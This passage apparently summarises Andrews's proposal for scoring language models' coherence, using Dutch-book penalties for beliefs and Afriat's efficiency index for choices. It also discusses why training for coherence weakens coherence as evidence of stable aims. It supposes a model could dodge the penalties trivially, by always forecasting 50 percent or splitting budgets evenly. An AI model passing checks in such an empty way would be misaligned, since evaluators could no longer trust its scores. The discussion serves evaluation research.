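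For beliefs, the penalty is the most that a bettor could be sure of winning from the model per dollar staked. Suppose a model gives rain and no rain a probability of 60 percent each. The bettor sells the model half of a $1 ticket on each outcome at those prices. He receives 60 cents, pays out 50 cents whatever the weather, and keeps 10 cents, so the penalty is 0.1. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when some probability function fits all the model's answers.

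For choices between goods, the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index. The tea buyer's penalty would be 0.2. Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when a record violates GARP, if one basket costs exactly the same as another, but he proves that drawing prices at random avoids this. A third penalty, based on work by Echenique and Saito, tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain how a model divides its money between tickets that pay out in different circumstances.

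Because the theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions, a model with no penalty has passed every test of that kind of rationality that those answers allow. The number and variety of the questions still matter. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, and its efficiency index averaged above 0.997 in each of four areas. With only two goods and ordinary prices, requiring transitivity did not make that test any stricter.

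Andrews also suggests asking the same question in several wordings and counting any inconsistency between the answers as a violation. This stipulates in advance that rewording a question doesn't change the options, so a developer can't later excuse a violation by redescribing them. He would assign the model one role for each batch of questions, because its answers as a forecaster need not agree with its answers as a shopper.

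He has not yet tried the proposal on a model, but he cites related experiments in which training reduced inconsistency. He also stresses that coherence isn't enough, since a model's beliefs and aims may be coherent but terrible. They may also be trivial. A model could avoid the penalty for choices by always spending half its budget on each good, and the penalty for beliefs by always assigning a 50 percent probability to both rain and no rain.

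Training a model to be coherent can make its coherence weaker evidence that it has stable aims. This is an inference from how evidence works, not an experimental finding. Suppose that without such training, 90 percent of models with stable aims would pass a coherence test, and 30 percent of models without them would. Passing then multiplies the odds that a model has stable aims by three. If training raises these figures to 99 and 95 percent, passing multiplies the odds by only about 1.04. The circularity returns in a weaker form, because developers have produced the coherence they might have cited as evidence.

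If a model passes by answering a large and varied set of questions coherently, we can still expect it to answer similar ones coherently, whatever the cause. If it is also coherent on questions quite unlike those in its training, such as Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, that suggests the training taught it something more general than how to pass. But passing would not support Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherent values emerge without anyone putting them there. Testing that claim requires models that nobody has trained to be coherent. Such models may already be hard to find, because people who rate answers during ordinary training may well mark a model down for contradicting itself.

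Andrews cites two studies of forecasting. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on how events turned out and found that its forecasts became more consistent, although they had not trained it for consistency. That consistency is a by-product of learning about the world, so it can still be a sign of accuracy. But a model trained only for consistency could become just as consistent by learning to forecast a 50 percent chance of rain every day.
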